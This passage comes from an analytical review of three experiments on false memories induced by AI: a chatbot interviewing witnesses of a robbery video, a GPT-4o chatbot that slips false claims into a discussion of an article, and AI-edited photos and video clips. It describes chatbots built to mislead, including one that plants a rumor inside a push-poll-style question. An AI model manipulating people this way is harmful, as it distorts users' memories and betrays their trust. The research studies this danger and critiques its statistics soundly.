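If that is what happened, the score combines how confident people were in their false memories with how many people had any. Suppose everyone with a false memory scores 1.5. If a third of one group and two thirds of another have a false memory, the group averages are 0.5 and 1.0. The second group looks twice as confident, although the people with false memories are equally confident in both.

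This may have happened in the real data. Based on the published figures, average confidence among people with at least one false memory could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7 in the control group and from about 1.0 to 1.4 in the generative chatbot group. Those who were wrong may have been equally confident in both groups, or even more confident in the control group. The chatbot might still have increased confidence, but "twice as confident" is almost certainly too strong.

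The one-week scores have the same problem. The control group's false memories nearly doubled over the week and its score rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.68, as would be expected if the score partly counts false memories. After a week, the generative chatbot group scored significantly higher than both the control group (P = 0.004) and the pre-scripted group (P = 0.034). Chan and colleagues see the difference between the chatbots as a sign of the language model's particular influence, but it could also arise because more people in the generative group had a false memory to score.

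The scores for true memories are easier to interpret, since presumably everyone remembered some things correctly. They hardly differed between the groups in either test and fell slightly in every group over the week. The chatbot's feedback does not seem to have made people surer of their memories in general. The false information also did not reduce their confidence in what they remembered correctly, even though a supposed police system had just told some of them that they were wrong.

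### Who had more false memories?

Chan and colleagues also examined whether 16 characteristics, ranging from age and education to how trustworthy people found the AI system, were related to the number of false memories in the first test. They used a statistical model that estimated each relationship while the other characteristics stayed the same, and found that three were significant.

People had more false memories if they were less familiar with chatbots (P = 0.0003), more familiar with AI technology in general (P = 0.001), or more interested in crime investigations (P = 0.012). With this many characteristics in one model, about one would probably be significant by chance. Interest in crime investigations is the most likely to be a chance result. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the other two because their P values are lower.

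Strangely, though, the two results point in opposite directions. The preprint suggests that people who have rarely used chatbots are less skeptical of them, and that people who know AI only in a general way may be unaware that chatbots make things up. That is possible, but people who are familiar with AI are usually familiar with chatbots too, and when two characteristics overlap this much, a model can show opposite effects for them that mean little separately. Here the two effects are similar in size, so they roughly cancel out for someone who scores high on both. The results therefore don't show that knowing about AI makes people easier to mislead.

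The team's third preregistered hypothesis was that age, gender and education would alter the chatbots' effect. None of the three was significant. Chan and colleagues interpret the hypothesis generously and describe it as supported because some individual factors mattered.

The published model doesn't test whether the difference between the groups was larger for some people than for others, so it can't show that a characteristic alters the effect of a chatbot. It shows who had more false memories overall. A crime enthusiast might have more of them under any kind of questioning, or might just be more inclined to say yes.

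The preprint suggests that the perceived authority or credibility of AI systems may contribute to false memories, but people who rated the AI system as more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories (P = 0.40). Neither emotional reactions to the video nor the effort the session required significantly predicted false memories. With 200 people, the study could have missed modest effects, so these results only make large ones less likely.

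The interview study found no age effect, unlike earlier research. Loftus and colleagues report that older adults and young children accept misinformation more readily than young adults do. The interview study had no children, and its sample, recruited online, may have included few very old people.

Their review also describes research in which people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in exceptional detail, accepted misinformation as often as anyone else. In another experiment, people who fell for misinformation about a video they had watched were not especially likely to make errors in other false-memory tasks, such as remembering words that were not on a list. Loftus and colleagues quote two other researchers' conclusion that "there is no false memory trait". If that is right, a witness who resisted this chatbot could still be misled by a different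 interviewer, and three correlations from one robbery video are not a sound basis for deciding which witnesses are safe to question.

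## What happened when a chatbot misstated an article people had read?

In the interview study, the researchers wrote the misleading questions, and GPT-4 only commented on the answers. In the article study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a chatbot include false claims in a discussion of an article that participants had just read. Participants who talked to this chatbot had more false memories about the article than any other group. A written summary containing false claims had a much weaker effect, if any.

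### Three articles and five groups

The researchers recruited 180 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds participants for online studies. Their average age was 35, and half were women. Each person read one of three articles, chosen at random. The articles covered Thai politics after the 2023 election, how funding affects drug development, and shoplifting in the UK.

After a short filler task, the researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 36. The control group received nothing further. Two groups read a summary of the article, and two discussed the article with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other a misleading one. An August 2024 version of the language model GPT-4o wrote the summaries and the chatbot's messages. The misleading versions mixed false claims with real points from the article.

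Every group included twelve readers of each article, so an unusually confusing article could not have caused the differences between groups. But twelve readers are too few to show whether the false claims worked equally well for all three topics.

Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about real key points, and the other five, the critical items, were about the false claims. Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, so people who had no idea did not have to guess. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

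The test asked participants whether they had read each claim in the article, not whether the claim was true. Someone who believed everything the chatbot wrote could still get every critical item right by remembering which claims had come from the chatbot. A "yes" to a false claim is therefore at least a failure of source monitoring. Pataranutaporn told Flam that this makes memory manipulation very different from fooling people with deepfakes. "People don't usually question their own memory," Pataranutaporn said. Nobody has to build a fake newspaper website if people can be convinced that they once read something in the real newspaper.

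### A rumor followed by a question

The shoplifting article described security measures in British shops. According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the study, the misleading chatbot picked up on a participant's mention of regulation and brought up rumors about government security grants for small shops. The grants, it suggested, were really a pretext for funding surveillance systems. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. (The post gives this as an example from the paper but introduces it with "something like", so the chatbot's exact words may have been different.)

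The final question is reasonable, and a person could answer it at length without considering whether the claim about the grants was true. Loftus has studied a similar technique in push polls, political surveys designed to spread a claim rather than collect opinions. Flam gives the example of a pollster who asks what people would think of Joe Biden if they knew he had been convicted of tax evasion, though he had not been.

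The interview study's question about a security camera also assumed a false detail, but participants had to think back to the video to answer it, which gave them a chance to notice that they remembered no car. The participant who doubted that any robber had a tattoo seems to have checked their memory in this way. A question about security and privacy asks for an opinion, so participants could answer it without thinking back to the article.

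The chatbot also presented the claim about the grants as a rumor, not as something in the article. Anyone who later reported reading it there had lost track of both where the claim came from and the fact that it was hearsay. Loftus and Pickrell's idea of a tag that slowly decays does not explain this very well, because the test came soon after the conversation. Perhaps people never stored much of a tag, since they were busy working out what they thought about surveillance.

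The chatbot could also fit a false claim to whatever the participant had just brought up, whereas everyone in the interview study got the same list of questions. A claim that seems to follow from your own remark is probably harder to recognize as new.

### What the comparisons show

With five groups, the researchers could separate several possible causes of false memories.

| Comparison | What differed | Result for false memories |
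|---|---|---|
| Misleading chatbot and control | A conversation containing false claims | 2.92 times as many with the chatbot |
| Misleading chatbot and honest chatbot | The false claims | More with the misleading chatbot |
| Misleading chatbot and misleading summary | Conversation or reading | Significantly more with the chatbot |
| Misleading summary and control | A text containing false claims | Slightly more with the summary, not significant |
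| Misleading summary and honest summary | The false claims | Slightly more with the misleading summary, not significant |

The figure of 2.92 comes from *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, which calls it both an increase "by 2.92 times" and a near tripling. The second description is probably right. The post does not give the control group's rate, so the ratio could describe very different results. If the control group gave false answers to 10% of the critical items, the misleading chatbot group gave them to about 29%. If the control group's rate was 30%, the chatbot group's was about 88%. The interview study's ratio was not far off (about 3.4 right after the session), but the two chatbots may not have misled people to the same degree.

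The honest conditions make this experiment easier to interpret than the interview study, whose control group skipped the questioning. Like the misleading chatbot group, people in the honest chatbot group discussed the article with GPT-4o and took the test later than the control group. If talking to an AI system, waiting longer or getting tired had been enough to produce the false memories, the honest chatbot group should have had about as many as the misleading chatbot group. It had fewer, so the false claims caused the difference. The honest conditions can't show whether a human discussion partner making the same claims would have produced as many false memories.

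### Did the misleading summary cause false memories?

In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary "increased false memory occurrence". But Hedrih reports that people who read this summary had only slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, and that the difference could have been due to chance.

The two statements are compatible. The misleading summary group had a higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the abstract uses "significantly" only for the chatbot. Still, "increased" is a poor word for such a result because it implies that the summary caused the extra errors, and the experiment did not provide good evidence of that.

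The article experiment also didn't provide good evidence that misleading summaries are harmless. In the interview study, the misleading survey roughly doubled the control group's false memories. With 36 people per group instead of 50, and similar variation between people, an experiment would have only about a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size, and less after adjusting for the ten possible comparisons among five groups. The article experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summary, and the later experiment from Georgetown and the University of Washington found that misleading AI summaries had a large effect on memory for a video.

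This uncertainty does not undermine the study's main claim, which is about the difference between the chatbot and the summary. Testing that claim requires comparing the two misleading groups directly. Comparing each with the control group is not enough, because one result might fall just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it even if the two groups barely differed from each other. According to MIT Media Lab, the chatbot produced significantly more false memories than misinformation delivered as text.

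The lab's wording is too broad in another way. It compares the chatbot with "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods", but the only misleading text in the experiment was a summary generated by GPT-4o. A rumor in a newspaper column or a social media post might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

### Why might a conversation mislead people more?

You might expect the summary to mislead readers more than the discussion, because a summary is supposed to contain only what is in the article, and a reader who trusts it has good reason to think its claims came from there. A chatbot in a discussion can bring in outside material, and in the example about the grants it apparently did so openly.

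According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, the research team's explanation is that people can keep a critical distance from a text, but in a conversation they cooperate to keep it going, and so they follow the chatbot's reasoning less critically. That is plausible, and the push-poll style of question would encourage it, but comparing the five groups can't rule out simpler explanations.

One possible explanation is effort. Participants in the chatbot groups had to write replies, and someone who has just written an opinion on shop surveillance has thought about it harder than someone who read one sentence about it in a summary. People tend to remember what they have thought about. If effort explains the difference, a misleading summary followed by a few opinion questions on paper might produce as many false memories as a chatbot.

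Another possible explanation is repetition. A summary can state a false claim once, while a chatbot may repeat it each time the participant responds. Repetition may also have contributed to the generative chatbot's effect in the interview study. The two misleading conditions in the article study may also have differed in how long they took and how much of that time was spent on the false claims.

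A future experiment could separate these explanations by having some participants read a transcript of another person's conversation with the misleading chatbot. They would see the same claims just as often but would not take part. If they had as many false memories as the people who talked to the chatbot, the stronger effect of conversation would come from what the chatbot wrote, whereas if they had fewer, taking part would itself matter.

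### Forgetting what the article did contain

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also correctly recognized fewer of the article's ten real points than any other group did. Some people tend to say yes when they are unsure, and if the chatbot had only made them readier to do so, they would have said yes to more of the real points as well as the false ones. Instead, they said yes to more false points and fewer real ones, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

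This could have happened in at least two ways. The false claims may have taken up time and attention that the honest chatbot spent on real points. Or some participants may have noticed that the conversation did not match the article, begun to doubt their memory of the whole article, and answered "unsure" to points they would otherwise have recognized.

The sources differ on whether the misleading summary also reduced how much of the real information people retained. Flam, citing Pataranutaporn, writes that people retained less after either a misleading summary or a misleading chat. Hedrih reports a significant drop only for the chatbot, because the summary group's result was again too close to the others to rule out chance. As with the false memories, Pataranutaporn seems to have been describing the direction of the averages.

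The misleading chatbot group was also less confident in its true memories than the honest groups were. The researchers conclude that the AI interventions "diminished participants' confidence in recalling accurate information". But the honest groups had just reviewed the real points, which would probably make anyone more confident. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the benefit of honest review rather than damage from the false claims. The control group, which did not review the material, is the better comparison for measuring damage, but Hedrih reports the confidence result only relative to the honest groups.

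In the interview study, Chan and colleagues did compare confidence in true memories with that of a control group and found no significant difference.

### Who was more susceptible?

Participants also rated their familiarity with AI, their general, visual and verbal memory, and their distrust of official information. The coverage reports only one finding about susceptibility, which concerns education. According to *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, more educated people were slightly more likely to form false memories, perhaps because they engaged more deeply with the chatbot.

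The blog post presents this as a "harsh truth" about educated people, which is far too strong. The reported effect is slight and may be due to chance, and the interview study found no significant effect of education. If deeper engagement were the reason, the effect should appear mainly in the chatbot groups and hardly at all among people who read summaries. With 36 people per group, the study was too small to test that well.

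According to the same post, some people went on believing the false information even after they learned the truth. This claim calls for caution because participants took the memory test right after the summary or conversation, and Hedrih, in describing the procedure, doesn't mention anyone correcting the false claims and then testing memory again.

### How far do the results apply?

The article study tested people only immediately, which is a serious limitation. In the interview study, the ratio between the generative chatbot group and the control group fell by almost half within a week. The near tripling in the article study might have shrunk in the same way, or it might have grown if people forgot which claims came from the chatbot faster than they forgot the claims themselves.

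Hedrih also points out that the articles had no particular personal relevance to participants, who each had only one source of information. Outside an experiment, someone who cares about a subject usually has several sources and can look up a surprising claim. Most participants in an American study probably knew little about Thai elections or British shop grants, so they were less able to recognize a false claim than, say, a British shopkeeper who had applied for one of the grants.

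The order of events was also unusual, because participants read the whole article before discussing it. People often ask a chatbot for a summary instead of reading the article. Someone who has never read it has no memory of it to distort. That person may still form a false belief about its contents, perhaps more easily than the participants did, but the article study did not measure this.

The researchers designed the misleading chatbot to deceive, so its results are most relevant to people who deliberately use chatbots to spread false claims, such as a political campaign that runs a push poll through one. An ordinary chatbot that gets a fact wrong hasn't been instructed to hide the error in the background of a question, so its mistakes may be easier to notice.

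## What did the photograph study find?

In the photograph study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues put false information into altered versions of pictures that people had already seen, whereas the chatbots in the interview and article studies gave it in words. The control group gave false answers on 18.9% of the critical items, compared with 31.4% for people who saw the edited photographs and 38.7% for people who saw five-second clips made from them. The edits clearly caused more errors, but it is less certain that animating a photograph made it more misleading, or that the edits made people surer of their errors.

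### Two looks at the same pictures

The researchers recruited 200 participants through CloudResearch, as they did for the article study. All lived in the United States, and half were women. Their ages ranged from 20 to 73, with an average of 38. The consent form said the study might involve deception. The introduction then told participants that they would see a set of images followed by "filtered" versions and give feedback on the filter.

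Participants first swiped through the 24 original photographs, much as they would on Instagram. They had two minutes, an average of five seconds per picture. The set included politicians shaking hands, views from a trip and a portrait of a NASA astronaut. Because participants expected questions about a filter, they had little reason to memorize anything.

After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, all participants saw a second set of 24, labeled "AI-enhanced image". They could not go back to the originals. The researchers varied by group whether the second set contained edits and whether it consisted of still pictures or clips.

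| | Still pictures | Five-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | Control group: the originals again | Clips of unedited photographs |
| Edits | Edited photographs | Clips of edited photographs |

Psychologists call this a two-by-two design. Its advantage is that the effect of editing can be separated from the effect of animation. Had the researchers compared only the control group with the clips of edited photographs, nobody could tell whether the edits or the movement had caused the errors. (The paper gives 50 people for each group, but its percentages fit groups of 49, 50, 51 and 50.)

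The researchers edited 12 of the 24 photographs in Photoshop and left the other 12 unchanged. They describe nine of the edits, in three categories.

| What the edit targeted | Edits |
|---|---|
| People | Changing a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, and the gender of one person in a group |
| Objects | Adding a military vehicle, adding a stop sign, removing military uniforms |
| Environment | Removing melting ice, changing the time of day, changing the background |

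The researchers made the clips with Luma's Dream Machine. They mostly left the movement to the tool, but wrote extra prompts for a few images it handled badly. Even a clip of an unedited photograph may be inaccurate, because the tool invents everything after the first frame. For example, a bride about to smile in the photograph may be smiling two seconds into the clip.

### One question per picture

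In the memory test, participants saw each of the 24 photographs again with the key detail masked and answered one question about it, such as "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The critical items were the 12 questions about photographs that the researchers had edited for two of the groups.

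The mask kept participants from seeing the answer on the screen. But the rest of the picture matched both the original and the edited version, so it could remind them of either. To answer correctly, participants who remembered both versions had to work out which had come first.

Some questions were about things the edits had added, and others were about things they had removed. A tendency to say yes therefore matters less than in the interview study, where every false answer was a "yes". For example, a participant who answered "yes" to every question in the photograph study would have been right about the military uniforms and wrong about the military vehicle.

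The balance also makes some wrong answers hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees that the original showed uniforms may falsely remember people in ordinary clothes, or may just have forgotten the uniforms. The researchers counted both as false memories.

### How many answers were wrong?

The table gives the results for the 12 critical items. The "unsure" column is the total minus the false and correct answers.

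| Second set | False | Average number of false answers, out of 12 | Correct | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals again (control) | 18.9% | 2.27 | 66.2% | 15.0% |
| Clips of unedited photographs | 23.7% | 2.84 | 58.2% | 18.2% |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 3.77 | 53.9% | 14.7% |
| Clips of edited photographs | 38.7% | 4.64 | 43.8% | 17.5% |

In the study's best-known result, clips of edited photographs produced 2.05 times as many false memories as the control condition. The abstract of Pataranutaporn and colleagues' final CHI version repeats this ratio from the preprint, and MIT Media Lab rounds it to "up to 2 times". In absolute terms, the most misleading material added a little under two and a half wrong answers out of 12, and people in that group were still right more often than wrong.

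Edited still photographs produced 1.67 times as many false memories as the control condition. This is the better figure for judging the effect of a phone or website quietly altering a picture, since most such pictures are stills.

The control group saw the original photographs twice, which inflates both ratios. Its members had a second chance to notice whether the bride was smiling, while the people who saw edited photographs saw a false detail instead. Some of their extra errors may be ones that anybody would make after a single five-second look. The study did not include a group that saw the originals once and no second set, so the number of such errors is unknown.

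The researchers used the twelve photographs that were unedited in every condition to check that the groups were otherwise alike. If one group had happened to include people with worse memories, it should have made more errors on these photographs too. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of false, unsure and correct answers or in confidence in each, with P values from 0.43 to 0.93. This also suggests that seeing altered pictures affected people's memory of those pictures but did not confuse them about the whole set.

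### Which differences were significant?

The table gives the P values that the preprint lists for each pair of groups, with a dash where it lists no significant difference.

| Comparison | False memories | Correct memories | Confidence in false memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs and control | 0.00025 | 0.005 | – |
| Clips of edited photographs and control | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 0.014 |
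| Clips of unedited photographs and control | – | – | – |
| Clips of edited photographs and edited photographs | – | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Clips of edited and of unedited photographs | < 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| Edited photographs and clips of unedited photographs | – | – | – |

The methods section names the Bonferroni correction but the results section names Benjamini–Hochberg, as in the interview preprint. The listed P values appear to be uncorrected, because only uncorrected values agree with the overall tests that the paper reports alongside them. The effect of the edits on false memories remains significant after correction. The largest of its three P values is 0.00025, and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons raises that to 0.0015. The confidence results are much closer to the significance threshold.

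The preprint has other errors. It gives one P value as 8.246, although a probability can't be greater than 1 (0.8246 would make sense), and its interpretation of a test for normally distributed data is backwards. None of this undermines the main result, which is large and appears in every comparison where it should, but the smaller results deserve some caution.

### Did animation make the edits more misleading?

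False memories averaged 31.4% with the edited photographs and 38.7% when those photographs were converted into videos. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the conversion "further increases" the number of false memories, but they do not list the difference as significant, and their other results imply a P value of about 0.08 before any correction.

The evidence from correct answers is stronger. They fell by ten percentage points, from 53.9% to 43.8%, a significant difference. False answers accounted for about seven of those points and "unsure" answers for the other three. So people who saw the clips remembered the originals less well, but part of the drop came from doubt rather than false memory.

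The two-by-two design lets one average the effect of animation over the edited and unedited pictures, and the effect of editing over the stills and clips. The paper does not do this, though it is more powerful than comparing two groups at a time. Averaged this way, editing added about 14 percentage points to the rate of false memories and animation added about 6. The published averages and standard deviations imply a P value of roughly 0.01 for animation, so it probably had some effect. Editing and animation together showed no sign of adding more than the sum of their separate effects.

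Two details make the role of movement harder to interpret. The people in the clip groups presumably also saw the 12 untouched photographs as clips, yet they made no more errors on those than anyone else. If movement itself interfered with memory, it should have done so there too. People may also have remembered false details from the clips better because they looked at the clips for longer. The researchers gave people two minutes to view the originals but mention no limit for the second set, and a clip takes five seconds to watch, while a viewer can swipe past a still picture in one second.

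### Were people more confident in their errors?

On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence in false memories was 4.54 in the control group, 4.38 for clips of unedited photographs, 5.03 for edited photographs and 5.41 for clips of edited photographs. Only the last group was significantly more confident than the control group. Its average was 0.87 points higher, or 1.19 times the control group's.

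Yildirim and Leong's claims about overconfidence go further than this. They don't hold for people who saw edited photographs, who were about half a point more confident than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. But the reporters' wording was similar to the paper's. Its results section opens by attributing higher confidence to the edited images, and one heading in the discussion refers to "alarming confidence".

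Whether even the result for the clips is significant depends on how it is corrected for multiple comparisons. Its P value would rise from 0.014 to about 0.045 with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and to about 0.08, which is no longer significant, with Bonferroni.

As in the interview study, the averages may include zeros for people who had no false memories. The scores are too high to prove this, but they are consistent with it. Individual scores varied about twice as much in the control group as among people who saw edited photographs, and a few zeros would have that effect.

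If six people in the control group made no errors on the critical items and scored zero, excluding them would raise the group's average from 4.54 to 5.17. If one person who saw clips of edited photographs also scored zero, excluding that person would bring that group's average to 5.52, and the ratio of its average to the control group's would fall from 1.19 to about 1.07. If the researchers had already excluded people who scored zero, the ratio remains 1.19.

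Some real difference would not be surprising. Someone in the control group who wrongly recalls a smiling bride is probably guessing from what brides usually do, whereas someone who has just watched a clip of her smiling can recall an actual image, which feels different from guessing.

Confidence in correct answers did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.17). The researchers also combined accuracy and confidence in a single score, adding the confidence rating for each correct answer, subtracting it for each false one and ignoring "unsure" answers. With 12 critical items, the highest possible score is 84, and someone who answered "unsure" to everything would score 0. The control group averaged 32.1, the group that saw clips of unedited photographs 24.8, the group that saw edited photographs 15.8, and the group that saw clips of edited photographs 3.0.

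Pataranutaporn and colleagues connect the confidence result with the case of Steve Titus, whom an American court wrongly convicted of rape in 1980. The victim picked Titus out of a photo lineup with little confidence, but was much more certain by the trial, after suggestive procedures and further information from the police. Citing their own results, the researchers suggest that false material on social media could inflate a hesitant witness's confidence in the same way. Their experiment did not test this, and because they measured confidence only once, at the end, they could not see whether anyone's confidence grew.

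### Changing people, objects and surroundings

The researchers also compared the three categories of edits. They did not run significance tests on these figures and presented the comparison as exploratory.

| What the edit targeted | Control | Clips of unedited photographs | Edited photographs | Clips of edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
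| Environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |

Edits to people produced the most false memories in every group. The paper reports that edits to the environment produced the largest relative increase, to 2.2 times the control rate, but that figure doesn't match its percentages. The rate rose from 9.5% to 33.3%, which is 3.5 times the control rate, compared with 2.4 times for people and 2.3 times for objects.

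The environment's high ratio mostly reflects its low starting point. The increases from clips of edited photographs were similar in percentage points, at 26 for people, 24 for the environment and 21 for objects. The paper interprets the ratios to mean that memories of people are "less susceptible to additional distortion", yet it also lists among its contributions the finding that edits involving people had the most pronounced effect. The percentage-point increases support that finding, since edits to people also added the most among still photographs, at 23 points, compared with 15 for the environment and 5 for objects.

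The percentages come from just three photographs per category, so they are weak evidence about edits to people, objects and surroundings in general. A single edit that was unusually obvious, or unusually easy to accept, could account for a whole row of percentages. Changing a facial expression is also very different from changing a runner's ethnicity, though both count as edits to people.

The results for objects are the strangest. Editing objects in still photographs hardly affected the error rate, but the rate jumped by 16 points when the researchers animated the three edited pictures. Perhaps the added military vehicle was easy to overlook until it started moving. More than half of the overall gap between edited stills and clips made from edited stills comes from objects, so the evidence that clips mislead more than stills depends heavily on these three pictures.

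If each category contains three photographs and none belongs to two categories, three of the 12 edited photographs are missing from the table. Subtracting the nine classified photographs from the totals gives error rates for the missing three of 31% in the control group, 36% for clips of unedited photographs, 38% for edited photographs and 39% for clips of edited photographs. People were often wrong about these three whether or not they had seen an altered version, so either the questions were hard or the details were easy to miss. For the nine classified photographs, false answers rose from 14.7% in the control group to 38.4% for clips of edited photographs, a ratio of 2.6. The average ratio of 2.05 therefore combines edits that greatly increased false answers with edits that had little effect.

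The researchers also sorted the 12 photographs by subject, with four each of daily life, news, and documentary or archive pictures. False memories increased in all three categories, and the differences between the groups were significant in each. The evidence was weakest for daily life (P = 0.005), the category closest to the personal photographs on most people's phones.

### What the label told people

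Every picture in the second set had the label "AI-enhanced image". Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare this label to the notices social media platforms have begun to put on AI content, and conclude that such labels may not be enough to prevent false memories. Flam similarly writes that the manipulation works even when people know they are looking at AI-generated text and images.

The label did not prevent the errors, but "enhanced" is a vague and rather flattering word. It suggests better colors or a sharper focus, and the cover story about a filter would have encouraged that interpretation. The paper describes the label as telling people that AI had altered the content, which is more than the words convey. Nobody told participants that a person's expression might have changed or that a vehicle might have appeared, so they could have known that AI had processed a picture without knowing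 that the picture was wrong.

The label also didn't show which pictures had changed, so it gave viewers no reason to examine one more closely than another. It appeared on every picture, even though half of the photographs in the edited sets were untouched. According to the methods section, all four groups saw the label, including the control group, whose pictures had not been enhanced.

Every group saw the label. The researchers say they included it to investigate its effectiveness, but that would require another group that saw the edited photographs without it. The label might have prevented some errors or none. In other misinformation experiments, psychologists have tested a different treatment, a clear warning that details may be false.

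The paper recommends labels that make people think, for example by asking them whether a picture seems accurate. It cites research in which such prompts made people less likely to share misinformation. The idea is reasonable to test, but deciding not to share a post is a different task from remembering an earlier photograph correctly.

### Who had more false memories?

As in the interview study, the researchers used a statistical model to look for characteristics associated with more false memories. Of the model's eight estimates, only the one for age was significant (P = 0.01). Younger people had more false memories.

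The paper calls the effect of age small, but the model's estimate of 0.031 fewer false memories for each additional year adds up to almost one between a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old. That is more than a third of the difference between the control group and the people who saw clips of edited photographs. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure for a 30-year gap could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of a false memory to more than one and a half.

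This is the opposite of the age difference in earlier misinformation research. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that younger people see more AI-filtered pictures and so trust them more. Their data give this little support, because people who were more familiar with AI filters did not have significantly more false memories (P = 0.65). They also suggest that younger people may pay attention differently, which could be true but might have nothing to do with AI. Like the interview study's model, this one doesn't test whether age changed the effect of the false information, so younger participants may have made more mistakes about photographs in general. With eight estimates, there is also about an 8% chance that at least one would reach a P value of 0.01 by luck.

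Familiarity with AI filters did not protect people either, nor did skepticism (P = 0.17). Education, gender and people's ratings of their own memory also made no significant difference. The paper concludes that anyone could fall for altered media, regardless of background or expertise. But the skepticism scale measured distrust of official information, with statements such as "The official media provides false information". A person can distrust the government and still assume a wedding photograph is unaltered. Someone who habitually looks for signs of editing might have done better, but the researchers did not measure that habit.

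### Strangers' photographs, seen for a few seconds

The researchers acknowledge that they used only 24 images, recruited only in the United States, and showed the altered material once, briefly. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen the effect, as it has in earlier research on false memories. They also left out edits that could damage someone's reputation or stir up unrest, and the political figures in the set came from countries with little influence on American politics. An edited picture of a politician whom participants loved or hated might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

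The paper's main examples involve people's own lives. In one, a person uses AI to make a picture of a past event look happier and later remembers the event that way. In another, a camera's automatic filter removes bystanders from what turns out to be a photograph of a crime scene, and the photographer later gives false testimony. In a third, people attend a political rally and later see pictures that show a larger crowd.

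The participants were remembering a stranger's photograph they had looked at for about five seconds, not a wedding they had attended or a military vehicle they had stood near. If someone altered a bride's wedding album, the same edit might well fail, because she would have far more than one picture to go on, including how she felt and what people said to her. But people forget most of what happened even at their own weddings, and after ten years the album may be nearly all they have left. The study does not show which matters more. The researchers also did not test what happens when people edit their own pictures, although they suspect that people may eventually forget that they did.

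Participants completed everything, from the first photograph to the memory test, in one session, and the researchers did not test anyone again later. They acknowledge that they therefore can't say how long the false memories last or whether showing people the original photograph would correct them. Over time, people might forget the altered picture along with the original, or they might remember a smiling bride but forget which version of the picture she was in.

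## How do the photograph results compare with the chatbot results?

The most misleading material produced almost the same rate of false answers in the interview study (36.4%) as in the photograph study (38.7%). But relative to each study's control group, people in the interview study seem to have been misled much more. The table shows how the three experiments differed.

| | Interview study | Photograph study | Article study |
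|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 200 people in four groups | 200 people in four groups | 180 people in five groups |
| Event | A silent video of a robbery | 24 photographs | One of three articles |
| False information | Misleading questions, with or without a chatbot's feedback | Edited photographs, or clips made from them | False claims in a summary or a chatbot discussion |
| Delay before the false information | 2.5 minutes | 2 minutes | A short filler task |
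| Delay before the test | 2.5 minutes, then one week | None | None |
| Critical items | 5 of 25 questions | 12 of 24 questions | 5 of 15 questions |
| Answer format | Seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes" | Agree, disagree or unsure | Yes, no or unsure |
| Control error rate | 10.8% | 18.9% | – |
| Highest error rate | 36.4% | 38.7% | 2.92 times the control rate |

The generative chatbot, the clips of edited photographs, and the misleading chatbot that discussed an article produced the highest rates of false memory. Coverage of the article study gives a ratio but no rates.

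### Ratios, added errors and odds

Right after the session, people who had talked to the generative chatbot gave 3.4 times as many false answers as their control group, while people who saw clips of edited photographs gave 2.05 times as many as theirs. The gap is smaller in percentage points, with the chatbot adding 25.6 points to the control rate and the clips adding 19.8.

Counting false memories per person reverses the order. The chatbot group had 1.3 more than its control group, and the clip group had 2.4 more. But the photograph study involved attempts to falsify 12 details and the interview study only five, so the reversal mostly reflects the larger number of attempts.

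Researchers often use odds ratios to compare results like these. The odds of a false answer are the number of false answers divided by the number of other answers. In the interview study, 10.8% of the control group's answers were false, so the odds were about 0.12 (10.8 ÷ 89.2). In the chatbot group, 36.4% were false, so the odds were about 0.57 (36.4 ÷ 63.6). Dividing 0.57 by 0.12 gives an odds ratio of about 4.7. In the photograph study, the odds rose from 0.23 to 0.63, an odds ratio of about 2.7.

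An odds ratio of 4.7 compares odds, so it does not mean 4.7 times as many false answers. Unlike an ordinary ratio, it gives the same comparison whether you count false answers or all the others. The chatbot group gave 3.4 times as many false answers as its control group, and the clip group gave 2.05 times as many as its own. Counting the other answers instead makes the two effects look nearly equal, because the chatbot group gave 71% as many as its control group and the clip group gave 76%.

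### How much depends on the control groups?

The interview study's ratio is high in large part because its control group made few errors. An increase of 20 percentage points triples an error rate of 10% but only doubles a rate of 20%.

One way to allow for this is to estimate the share of answers that the false information changed, assuming its only effect was to make some answers false that otherwise would not have been. The chatbot's increase of 25.6 points is 29% of the 89.2% of answers that could have changed in this way, and the clips' increase of 19.8 points is 24% of 81.1%. If the chatbot had changed 29% of such answers in a group with the photograph study's control rate, about 42% of all answers would have been false. That is 2.2 times the control rate, close to the 2.05 times for the clips.

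The interview study's one-week test gives another check on the comparison, because by then its control group was making about as many errors as the photograph study's.

| | Generative chatbot, right after | Generative chatbot, one week later | Clips of edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's error rate | 10.8% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Misled group's error rate | 36.4% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
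| Ratio | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.05 |
| Added errors (percentage points) | 25.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| Odds ratio | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The clips produced stronger results on every measure than the chatbot did after one week. This is hardly evidence that pictures have a stronger effect, since nobody tested memory for the photographs after a week. The chatbot group's error rate barely changed between the two tests, so its lead over the clips disappeared almost entirely because its control group made more errors in the second.

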